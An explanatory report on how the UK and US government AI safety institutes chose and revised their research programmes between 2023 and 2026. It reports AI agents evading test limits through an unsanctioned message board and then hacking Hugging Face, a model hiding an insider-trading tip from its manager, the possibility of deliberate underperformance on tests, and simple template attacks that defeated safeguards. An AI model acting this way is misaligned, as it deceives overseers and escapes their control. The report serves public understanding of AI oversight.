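# How the UK and US government AI safety institutes set and revised their research portfolios, 2023 to 2026

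## What are the two institutes, and who decides what they study?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its scientists test the most capable AI models, often before public release, and advise ministers on the risks they find. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the US Commerce Department that also tests advanced models and helps develop standards for them. Each began in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute" and dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025. The American body changed its name again in autumn 2026, so this report calls the two bodies the UK institute and the US centre.

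An institute's research portfolio is the set of research programmes it runs and the share of people and money each receives. Three groups shape it: ministers decide what the institute is for, its directors and senior scientists choose projects within those limits, and AI companies decide how much of their unreleased work it can see.

### Position in government

The UK institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister that month and broke up the department, and its Secretary of State, Liz Kendall, left the government (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*). Specifically, it now sits in the Office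 for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that also houses No. 10, according to Koopman (2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). At the end of November, the institute's website still listed DSIT as its home.

The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, works for both Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office and the business department, and attends Cabinet. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) linked attending Cabinet to the government's duty to keep the country safe. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct the AI Security Institute. They presumably report to Narayan, who reports to Burnham, but they also write to Burnham directly, as in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser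 on AI until the end of September 2026, and has since become the institute's vice-chair. Burnham and Narayan welcomed the change in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The US centre sits lower in its department, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It stayed there when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 (NIST 2025; MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director, and that Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director. Raman then held both the centre's top post and the one above it, and reported to Lutnick.

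In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. The story came from the news site The Information, which cited unnamed officials, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. Cairncross left in November (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*), and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to run the cyber office for now (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). If the plan went ahead, some of the centre's senior officials answer to the White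 House while the centre itself still belongs to Commerce.

Lutnick renamed the US centre by announcement, and Burnham moved the UK institute the same way. A body without a basis in law is easy to redirect, and Congress had still not written the US centre into law in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to do so and to authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

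| From | Name | Head of government | Parent department | Responsible minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | | | | |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | DSIT | Michelle Donelan |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Rishi Sunak | DSIT | Michelle Donelan |
| July 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Keir Starmer (Labour) | DSIT | Peter Kyle |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | Keir Starmer | DSIT | Peter Kyle |
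| September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Keir Starmer | DSIT | Liz Kendall |
| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Andy Burnham (Labour) | Cabinet Office | Kanishka Narayan, minister for AI |
| **United States** | | | | |
| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Commerce (NIST) | Gina Raimondo |
| January 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Donald Trump (Republican) | Commerce (NIST) | Howard Lutnick, from February |
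| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Donald Trump | Commerce (NIST) | Howard Lutnick |
| Autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Donald Trump | Commerce (NIST) | Howard Lutnick |

### No power to compel

Neither body is a regulator. The UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British protection against AI risks, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and of a "power to stop".

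Ministers therefore ask companies to act voluntarily. In an October 2026 speech accompanying the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. At the end of November, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Narayan has promised to legislate where necessary, so this may change.

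The American arrangement is voluntary by design. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of the centre, gives it six tasks. One is to make "voluntary agreements" with developers, and none is to license models or hold back their release. In May 2025, shortly before the first renaming, Lutnick said "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits, arguing that companies' commitments cover only what the companies allow.

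Testing a model before its release, called pre-deployment testing, can still change what a company does, because it gives the developer a chance to fix what the testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But the developer decides whether to fix a problem and whether to delay the release until it is fixed.

### Four kinds of work

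Research at the two bodies falls under four headings: evaluations, alignment, effects on society, and security.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. In summer 2026, for example, the US centre assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. "Open-weight" means that Z.ai published the model's trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. The centre also develops testing methods. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

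Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as intended, and the research on how to do so. In July 2026, for example, several OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan about the incident in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). An alignment researcher would want to know what in the agents' training led them to work around the limits, and what different training would have prevented it. The UK institute separately lists a related subject called control, which is about how to oversee a system safely even if it is somewhat misaligned.

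Two of the UK AI Security Institute's research areas concern how the spread of AI affects people and institutions. The first, human influence, covers persuasion and the loss of individual autonomy. The second, societal resilience, covers how society can withstand the risks of widespread AI use. The institute ran large-scale experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds, and its researchers published the study in *Science*.

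Security work covers hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks and weapons development, and hidden flaws that an adversary could plant in a model. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models with those of closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This gap matters to anyone defending a network because an attacker can run an open model without the developer watching and can remove its safeguards, the measures that stop people from using a model to do harm.

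That comparison of hacking abilities is an evaluation as well as security work. The persuasion study also tested what models can do, and the Hugging Face incident was both an alignment failure and a security breach. Evaluation is a method and the other three headings are subjects, so much of the work belongs under two headings. This can make it hard to check a claim that an institute has moved "from safety to security". If staff run the same hacking test under a new heading after a renaming, the research has not changed.

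Even with that caution, the published lists differ. The UK institute's examples of its research areas are cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Autonomy covers whether models can do AI research on their own, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. The UK list covers all four headings. The US centre's six tasks fall almost entirely under evaluation and security, along with standards and representing American interests abroad. None mentions alignment, and the closest any comes to effects on society is a reference to "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' systems. The lists don't show how many people work on each subject.

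### Five influences on a portfolio

How an institute divides its effort depends on its remit, its money, its staff, its access to models and its permission to publish.

A remit is a government's statement of what a body is and isn't for. NIST directs the US centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which would make it harder for a researcher to justify work on more speculative concerns. Ministers can also add to a remit at short notice. In November 2026, Burnham's office announced that the UK institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

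Funding limits how many programmes an institute can run at once and how much computing power each can use. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year and could draw on more than £15 million for grants. Grants can widen the portfolio by paying outside researchers to study subjects that the institute's own staff cannot cover.

The institutes are limited by the specialists they can hire as well as by their budgets. People who can test the most advanced models can usually earn more at the companies that build them, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that the UK institute has recruited well despite lower pay. It has more than 100 technical staff, and their existing skills will tend to shape what it studies next.

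Access determines which models the researchers can study and how deeply. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are usually closed, so the institutes need the developer's consent to test them before release. Neither government needed consent to download GLM-5.2, an open model. An institute that lost access to unreleased models could still test open models and those already on sale, but it would learn of new dangers later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the UK institute's access has been under threat.

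People outside government can use or check the institutes' work only if the institutes are allowed to publish it. The directors' letter of November 2026 became public after Burnham asked the institute to publish it, and a Prime Minister who disliked its contents could presumably have kept it private. But the letter was advice to a minister, so its handling is not evidence that ministers vet the institute's scientific papers. In the United States, the centre leads unclassified evaluations, while other agencies handle classified testing, the results of which are not public. Companies also have an interest in what is published, since a developer that expects an embarrassing report has a reason to withhold its next model from the institutes.

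## How did the UK institute choose its first research programme in 2023 and 2024?

Rishi Sunak's government created the taskforce that became the UK institute mainly to help Britain build and use AI. Within seven months the taskforce had become a body for testing AI, and its work on adoption had gone to other parts of DSIT.

### From adoption to safety

In April 2023 Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems that are trained on very large data sets and can be used for many different tasks. The taskforce was to spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on buying them for public services, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023). Donelan promised to put safety and reliability first so that the public and businesses would trust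 AI enough to adopt it.

The emphasis shifted from adoption to safety in June, when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), the government made safety research a key focus for the months before an international AI safety summit that Britain was to host that autumn. AI companies had also promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), and Hogarth described its mission in a first progress report as building a team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Ministers did not explain the change of emphasis in these announcements. The summit was probably a major reason, since it gave the taskforce a deadline a few months away and an audience of foreign governments.

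When Hogarth arrived, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years in the field, which reached 50 by September. At the end of October, Hogarth (2023) reported a total of 150 years and 11 partner organisations. Some partners had already tested frontier models, including ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, which had checked whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyberattacks, and the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop tests of social effects.

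The taskforce's advisers included two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, as well as the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. National security officials were advising on the programme 17 months before the institute put "security" in its name.

### What ministers asked for

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he said its work would range "from social harms like bias and misinformation, through to the most extreme risks". He mentioned chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse, and described loss of human control as the least likely but most extreme case. The government repeated this range in a statement to the UK Parliament after the summit.

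Sunak also wanted to test AI before legislating, because he saw no sense in writing laws for a technology that the government did not yet understand. He said that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Testing would give ministers the understanding they lacked, and in the meantime they could cite it when asked what they were doing about AI.

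DSIT turned the speech into a remit in its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances". To do this, the institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out and support basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It would not be a regulator or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. Two other parts of the taskforce's mission, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability, stayed with DSIT's policy staff.

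The paper states that "both AI safety and security are in scope", which is relevant to the later change of name. DSIT used "AI security" only for protecting AI systems themselves against attack or theft. It defined "AI safety" as preventing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, so testing whether a model could help someone hack a power station counted as safety work.

### How the functions became teams

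Most of the new organisation worked on evaluation. In the institute's third progress report, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The researchers had already begun testing unreleased models. The institute was recruiting leaders for its cyber and safeguards teams, and Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, had joined to lead research on societal impacts.

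Basic safety research was further behind. A year before the institute changed its name, Hogarth recruited Geoffrey Irving, a leading alignment researcher at Google DeepMind who was best known for "debate", a proposed method for aligning AI systems more capable than people. Irving became a research director alongside Summerfield and Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford. But Hogarth could only promise news "in the coming months" about research beyond evaluations. For its information function, the institute ran the secretariat of an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired.

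Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced in October as a specialist in evaluating social harms, did not stay on, which affected the social side of the programme. Hogarth said the institute would find other ways to work with Chowdhury, partly so that she could concentrate on other projects.

### The February 2024 approach to evaluations

A few days after Hogarth's report, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, its first detailed account of what it would test. The starting point was a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology discussion paper, written for the summit, which had pointed to misuse, social harms and loss of control. The institute consulted companies and academics and settled on four subjects:

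- **Misuse:** whether a model makes it much easier to cause serious harm, with work limited at first to chemistry, biology and cyberattacks.
- **Societal impacts:** how dealing with AI systems affects people, and what tasks people use them for.
- **Autonomous systems:** whether a model can copy itself online, deceive people or build a more capable model.
- **Safeguards:** how well a model's protections stand up to people trying to get round them.

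The institute set two conditions for choosing these subjects. The risks had to be "both significant and plausible", and its staff or partners had to be able to study them already. The second condition favoured subjects that already had tests and experts, which may partly explain why the hard-to-measure effects of AI on society got less attention at first.

The UK institute could not test every model that companies released. It chose which to test by estimating how likely each was to have harmful capabilities, using the computing power used to train it as a rough guide, and by considering how many people would be able to use it. Both openly released and closed models were eligible.

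For each model, the researchers could start with automated tests, which score its answers to large sets of questions. These tests are broad but shallow, so the institute used them to decide what experts should examine more closely. In red-teaming, the experts then spend time probing the model's abilities and trying to break its safeguards. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a task that takes a series of steps.

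The institute illustrated the approach with demonstrations from the summit, but warned that they were not meant as robust research. Its own team tested a series of models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had a model manage a fictional company's investments and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and often denied having it when a simulated manager asked.

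The researchers also tested for bias by describing imaginary teenagers to a model and asking it for career advice. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to a teenager with affluent parents who liked French and history. When the same teenager had poorer parents, it recommended diplomacy 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian.

The institute then said it would build on the bias study by concentrating on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning AI's effects on people's minds and beliefs. DSIT had listed bias and discrimination among its evaluation priorities in November, but the institute left them out of its description of the societal impacts work in February. So the programme was already moving away from bias under Sunak, a year before the institute was renamed. Summerfield's background in neuroscience and Chowdhury's departure could both have contributed,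 although the institute gave neither as a reason.

### The May 2024 results

In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute published its first technical results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had tested five language models that were already public, which it identified only by colour.

The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer file or system. The best models solved more than half of 83 challenges written for high school students, but struggled with 12 written for university students. The researchers also wrote ten new challenges so that the models could not have seen the solutions in training, and the scores were similar.

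The institute tested the models on more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions. Most models did about as well as people with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. The comparison used little human data, because only two or three experts answered the questions in three of the four topics.

The agent tests mostly covered software engineering. Two models completed 20 to 40% of tasks that would take an expert less than an hour. No model completed any of the long tasks, which could take an expert up to 20 hours.

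The safeguards did worst. When the researchers asked harmful questions directly, most models refused most of them, although one complied with up to 28% of the questions in one set. When the researchers used simple attacks, such as inserting the question into a prepared template, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so their answers to the harmful questions were probably still correct.

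These scores are now out of date. The AI Security Institute has since studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes "an extraordinary pace of development". The May results still show what the institute had measured by then. They covered misuse, autonomy and safeguards, but not societal impacts, which the institute said it was still researching. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* quotes the institute's aim of developing better tests "with an emphasis on national security-related risks".

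The institute gave developers detailed findings on their own models. It did not tell the public which models it had tested, so customers could not use the results to choose between products.

### Inspect

To run these tests, the institute's engineers wrote a software library called Inspect, which they released in May 2024 for anyone to use and modify. Testers use it to score a model on particular abilities, such as knowledge, reasoning or acting autonomously, as Say explains in *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*. The library handles the repetitive parts of an evaluation, such as sending prompts to a model, holding a longer conversation with it, giving it tools, and having a second model grade the answers.

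By November 2024 other governments and some leading AI developers were using Inspect, and the institute had released dozens of ready-made evaluations for it. Inspect was the easiest for outsiders to use of everything the institute made in its first year, because it didn't depend on confidential access to models or on secret test questions.

### What the first year changed

Two reviews in autumn 2024 described what the institute had learned. The AI Safety Institute published the more technical one, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in October. Its main practical lesson was that testers need more time and deeper access than companies tend to give them.

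The researchers wanted access to a version of each model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so they could see what it was able to do. They also wanted to switch off other safeguards, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk regularly with the developer's own testers.

Companies often gave the institute a model just before release, so researchers designed their experiments and drafted their reports before it arrived. They were also trying out a tiered system. Automated tests would come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If these found something worrying, staff would spend another week or two testing the model by hand, then several weeks on full red-teaming or human studies. The institute acknowledged that if an automated test missed a dangerous ability, nobody would run the slower test that would have found it.

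The researchers had also concluded that a test score means little without an account of how the capability it measures could lead to harm. They began working out how particular capabilities could result in particular disasters, often using sensitive information about who might try to cause them. They hoped to use this work to set thresholds, levels of capability at which a developer should have to act.

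In November, Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, gave a broader account in *Our First Year*. By their count, the institute had evaluated 16 models, including some jointly with the US centre. They planned to test for more threats and work with more companies, and wanted people outside the institute to do far more of the research. The institute was now funding outside work on the systemic risks of AI and looking for collaborators on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

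Two of these changes had begun before the summer. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth called agents "a big topic internally", because a model that can act might help a criminal carry out an attack as well as plan it. He also argued that many risks come from how people use a model, and announced a programme to study whether society could withstand them.

Labour won the general election in July 2024, between the fourth progress report and the autumn reviews. The institute's main subjects stayed the same:

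| Subject | DSIT's founding paper, November 2023 | Approach to evaluations, February 2024 | *Early lessons*, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biology, chemistry, weapons, persuasion, disinformation | Chemistry, biology, cyberattacks | Chemistry, biology, cyberattacks |
| Effects on society | Psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination, democracy | Effects on people who use AI, and what they use it for | Manipulation of beliefs, quality of advice, criminal misuse, social destabilisation |
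| Autonomy | Deception, self-replication, resisting intervention | Deception, self-replication, building better AI | Acting in ways that limit human oversight |
| Safeguards | Limits of safeguards, security of models | Resistance to attack | Resistance to attack |

The row on society changed the most. Bias disappeared from it under the Conservatives, and criminal misuse had joined it by Labour's first autumn. The institute dated that addition only to "the last year", so it may also have come before the election. Either way, nothing in these lists suggests that the new ministers redirected the research.

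### Was testing the right place to start?

Testing suited an organisation that had to show results quickly. Hogarth's team presented its first demonstrations at the summit less than five months after he took over, and basic research would have produced little by then. Tests also produced the evidence Sunak had asked for, which ministers could use before deciding whether to legislate.

DSIT also noted in the founding paper that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody else could check the results. It told the institute to do research that others could not or would not do. The institute could run tests that a university could not, because it had been promised early access to models and had security officials to advise it.

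Critics doubted that the tests could show whether a model was safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published the same month as the test results, set out three objections. A developer can train a model on the test questions. Small changes after a test can alter how a model behaves, so a result for one version may not hold for the version customers use. And safety depends on where and how people use a product, which a laboratory test of the underlying model can't capture. *Under the radar?* (2024), a longer study by the same organisation, drew on interviews with 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society. It concluded that evaluations were most useful for exploring risks and least ready to serve as a condition for putting a model on sale.

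Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue more generally that a test shows only the minimum a model can do, because a model may fail a task simply because the tester has not found the right way to use it. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several. The same caution applies to the institute's finding that no model could complete the long agent tasks. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned model might fail a test deliberately, in which case better tools would not help.

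The institute had conceded most of this from the beginning. DSIT wrote in the founding paper that evaluations "alone are not sufficient" and might have fundamental limits, and that the institute would not declare any system safe. A year later Ilott and Leung wrote: "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model." They defended the tests as a way for governments to anticipate risks and decide whether to intervene. This is a good answer to the criticism that tests cannot certify a model, since the institute never offered to certify any. Their defence also fits Barnett and Thiergart's own view that evaluations are valuable as long as nobody relies on them as the main protection.

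The reply does not address the Ada Lovelace Institute's other complaint, that a bad test result did not oblige anyone to act. Ada Lovelace researchers wanted the UK institute to have legal powers to demand access to models and block dangerous releases. They cited reports that three of the four main developers had failed to share their latest models before release. Relations seem to have improved later, since Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the UK institute to test their most advanced models. But Ilott and Leung did not say how many of the 16 models the institute had seen before release.

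Ilott and Leung also welcomed the Labour government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. Two years later, the institute still lacks legal powers over developers.

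## What did the US institute set out to study between 2023 and January 2025?

The US centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, was set up inside a standards agency and began with a list of guidance to write. It published guidance before it published any test results, whereas the UK institute had started with testing.

### The executive order and the announcement

The mandate came from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to publish guidelines for developing AI safely and procedures companies could use to red-team their own models. It also required NIST to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity,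 but it did not create an institute.

Much of this work concerned "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Such a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automate cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. By including deception in the definition, Biden gave NIST grounds to study alignment as well as misuse.

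The order required companies developing these models to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results to the Commerce Department, but the US centre had no power to demand a model for testing.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute on 1 November 2023 at the AI safety summit in Britain, and told academics and companies in the audience that she would want their help, according to Rappler. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, particularly on evaluating the most advanced models. It would help develop standards for testing and securing AI and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places for researchers to test AI systems.

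NIST's standards are mostly voluntary for companies, so a centre based there was always likely to produce voluntary guidance. Two weeks later, Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said she wanted to combine "ambitious voluntary measures" with standards and evaluations, and to build "a new measurement science for trustworthy AI" (NIST, 2023).

### Who led the work

In February 2024 Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Kelly's job included coordinating with other government agencies, and Tabassi led the main technical programmes, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

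Paul Christiano, who had advised the British taskforce, became the US institute's head of AI safety in April. He had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR grew. CDO Magazine's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Paul Christiano Named AISI's Head of AI Safety* (2024) reported that Raimondo hired him to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on abilities relevant to national security. Like the UK institute, which had hired Geoffrey Irving, the US institute now employed a prominent alignment researcher, but this did not mean that it was doing much alignment research.

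Two of the other appointees were Rob Reich, who was to represent the concerns of civil society, and Mark Latonero, who was to work with other countries (Werner, 2024, *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

### The strategic vision of May 2024

Raimondo released the centre's strategic vision in May 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce summarised the vision's two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The department also argued that "safety fosters innovation", much as Michelle Donelan had in London a year earlier.

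The goals in the institute's vision were to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread good safety practices, and support cooperation between organisations working on safety. The institute planned to test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluating them and reducing their risks, and carry out and coordinate technical research. It said this was needed because there were no standard measurements for frontier models, testing methods were immature, and countries were doing too little to coordinate their work.

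This was a broad programme for an organisation with a budget of about $10 million. Outside experts could help the centre with its guidance, and other agencies and the UK could help with its tests. It was harder to get such help with basic safety research, which may be why the centre had produced less of it by January 2025.

### Guidance on misuse

NIST released five documents and tools on 26 July 2024, the deadline Biden had set 270 days earlier. They included a guide to the risks of generative AI and Dioptra, free software for testing AI systems against attacks, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The U.S. AI Safety Institute's contribution was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft guide for developers.

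The draft recommends that a developer start by listing "threat profiles". Each combines a dangerous capability, someone who might use it, and what that person might do with it. Before training a model, the developer estimates its capabilities from those of similar models and decides how much risk would be unacceptable. The developer then protects the model against theft, measures the risks, and puts safeguards in place before release. Afterwards, the developer watches for misuse and tells the public how it is managing the risk.

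The centre acknowledged that the measurements would be hard. A model's score on one task may not predict how well it does on a similar one. An attacker may be willing to spend more time than a tester, or may need equipment and materials that no model can supply. It also said that developers lacked effective ways to judge whether their safeguards would work in real conditions.

The draft covered weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. It left out bias, discrimination and hallucination, and referred developers to other NIST and White House guidance on those. The UK institute had dropped bias from its description of its testing programme a few months earlier, so both institutes were focusing on a narrower set of harms before either changed its name.

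The draft also treated deception differently from Biden's order. The order had raised concerns about models using deception to evade human control, but the draft listed deception among the things a model might help a malicious person do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, welcomed the draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but asked for further guidance on accidents and misalignment.

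More than 70 experts commented on the draft. The centre released a second version on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump took office. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the changes. The second version added appendices on evaluation methods, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological misuse, and gave more weight to "marginal risk", meaning how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools.

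Marginal risk matters most to developers of open-weight models, who cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. If similar help is already available elsewhere, releasing another model may add little danger. The centre adapted its advice for these developers. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of the group's recommendations.

### The consortium and synthetic content

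The consortium that Raimondo had promised brought in companies, universities and civil society groups. It had about 280 members by autumn 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). Locascio had wanted members to work on guidelines, test environments, workforce skills and ways to authenticate content. The consortium gave the centre access to more expertise than it could afford to hire, although the number of members doesn't show how much work they did.

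Synthetic content means text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or significantly altered. Biden had asked the Commerce Department to report on ways to label it, detect it and trace where it came from. The department sent its final report to the White House, and NIST started a challenge to develop better detection methods. It is hard to tell how much of this the centre did itself, because other parts of NIST worked on the same subject.

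In November 2024 the centre helped launch an international network of AI safety institutes. The network's members and supporters committed more than $11 million to research, including work on synthetic content. Most of it was a South Korean pledge of $7.2 million over four years, according to SIIA, a software industry association. The US Agency for International Development committed $3.8 million for AI safety work in partner countries, so little of the money was for research at the centre.

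### Working with security agencies

Biden issued a national security memorandum in October 2024 that gave the US institute a central role in the government's testing of advanced AI. A month later, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, partly to carry out the memorandum, according to Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*.

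The centre chaired the taskforce. Its members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024). Ten national laboratories were also members, according to PNNL (2024), which is one of them. The members planned to test models for their relevance to nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. National security was therefore already a large part of the programme under Biden.

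### The joint tests of Claude and o1

The UK institute and the US centre agreed in April 2024 to test models together, share research and model access, and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. In August the US centre signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By the end of the year the two governments had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

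Each institute ran its own tests. In many of them, the model worked as an agent in an isolated computer environment. To test hacking skills, the US institute used 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. The UK institute used 47, 32 of them private. Its experts rated some challenges as "apprentice" level, meaning they required the skills of someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity.

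The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figures in brackets are for the best comparison model that the same institute tested.

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
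| Apprentice-level hacking challenges | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine learning models | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

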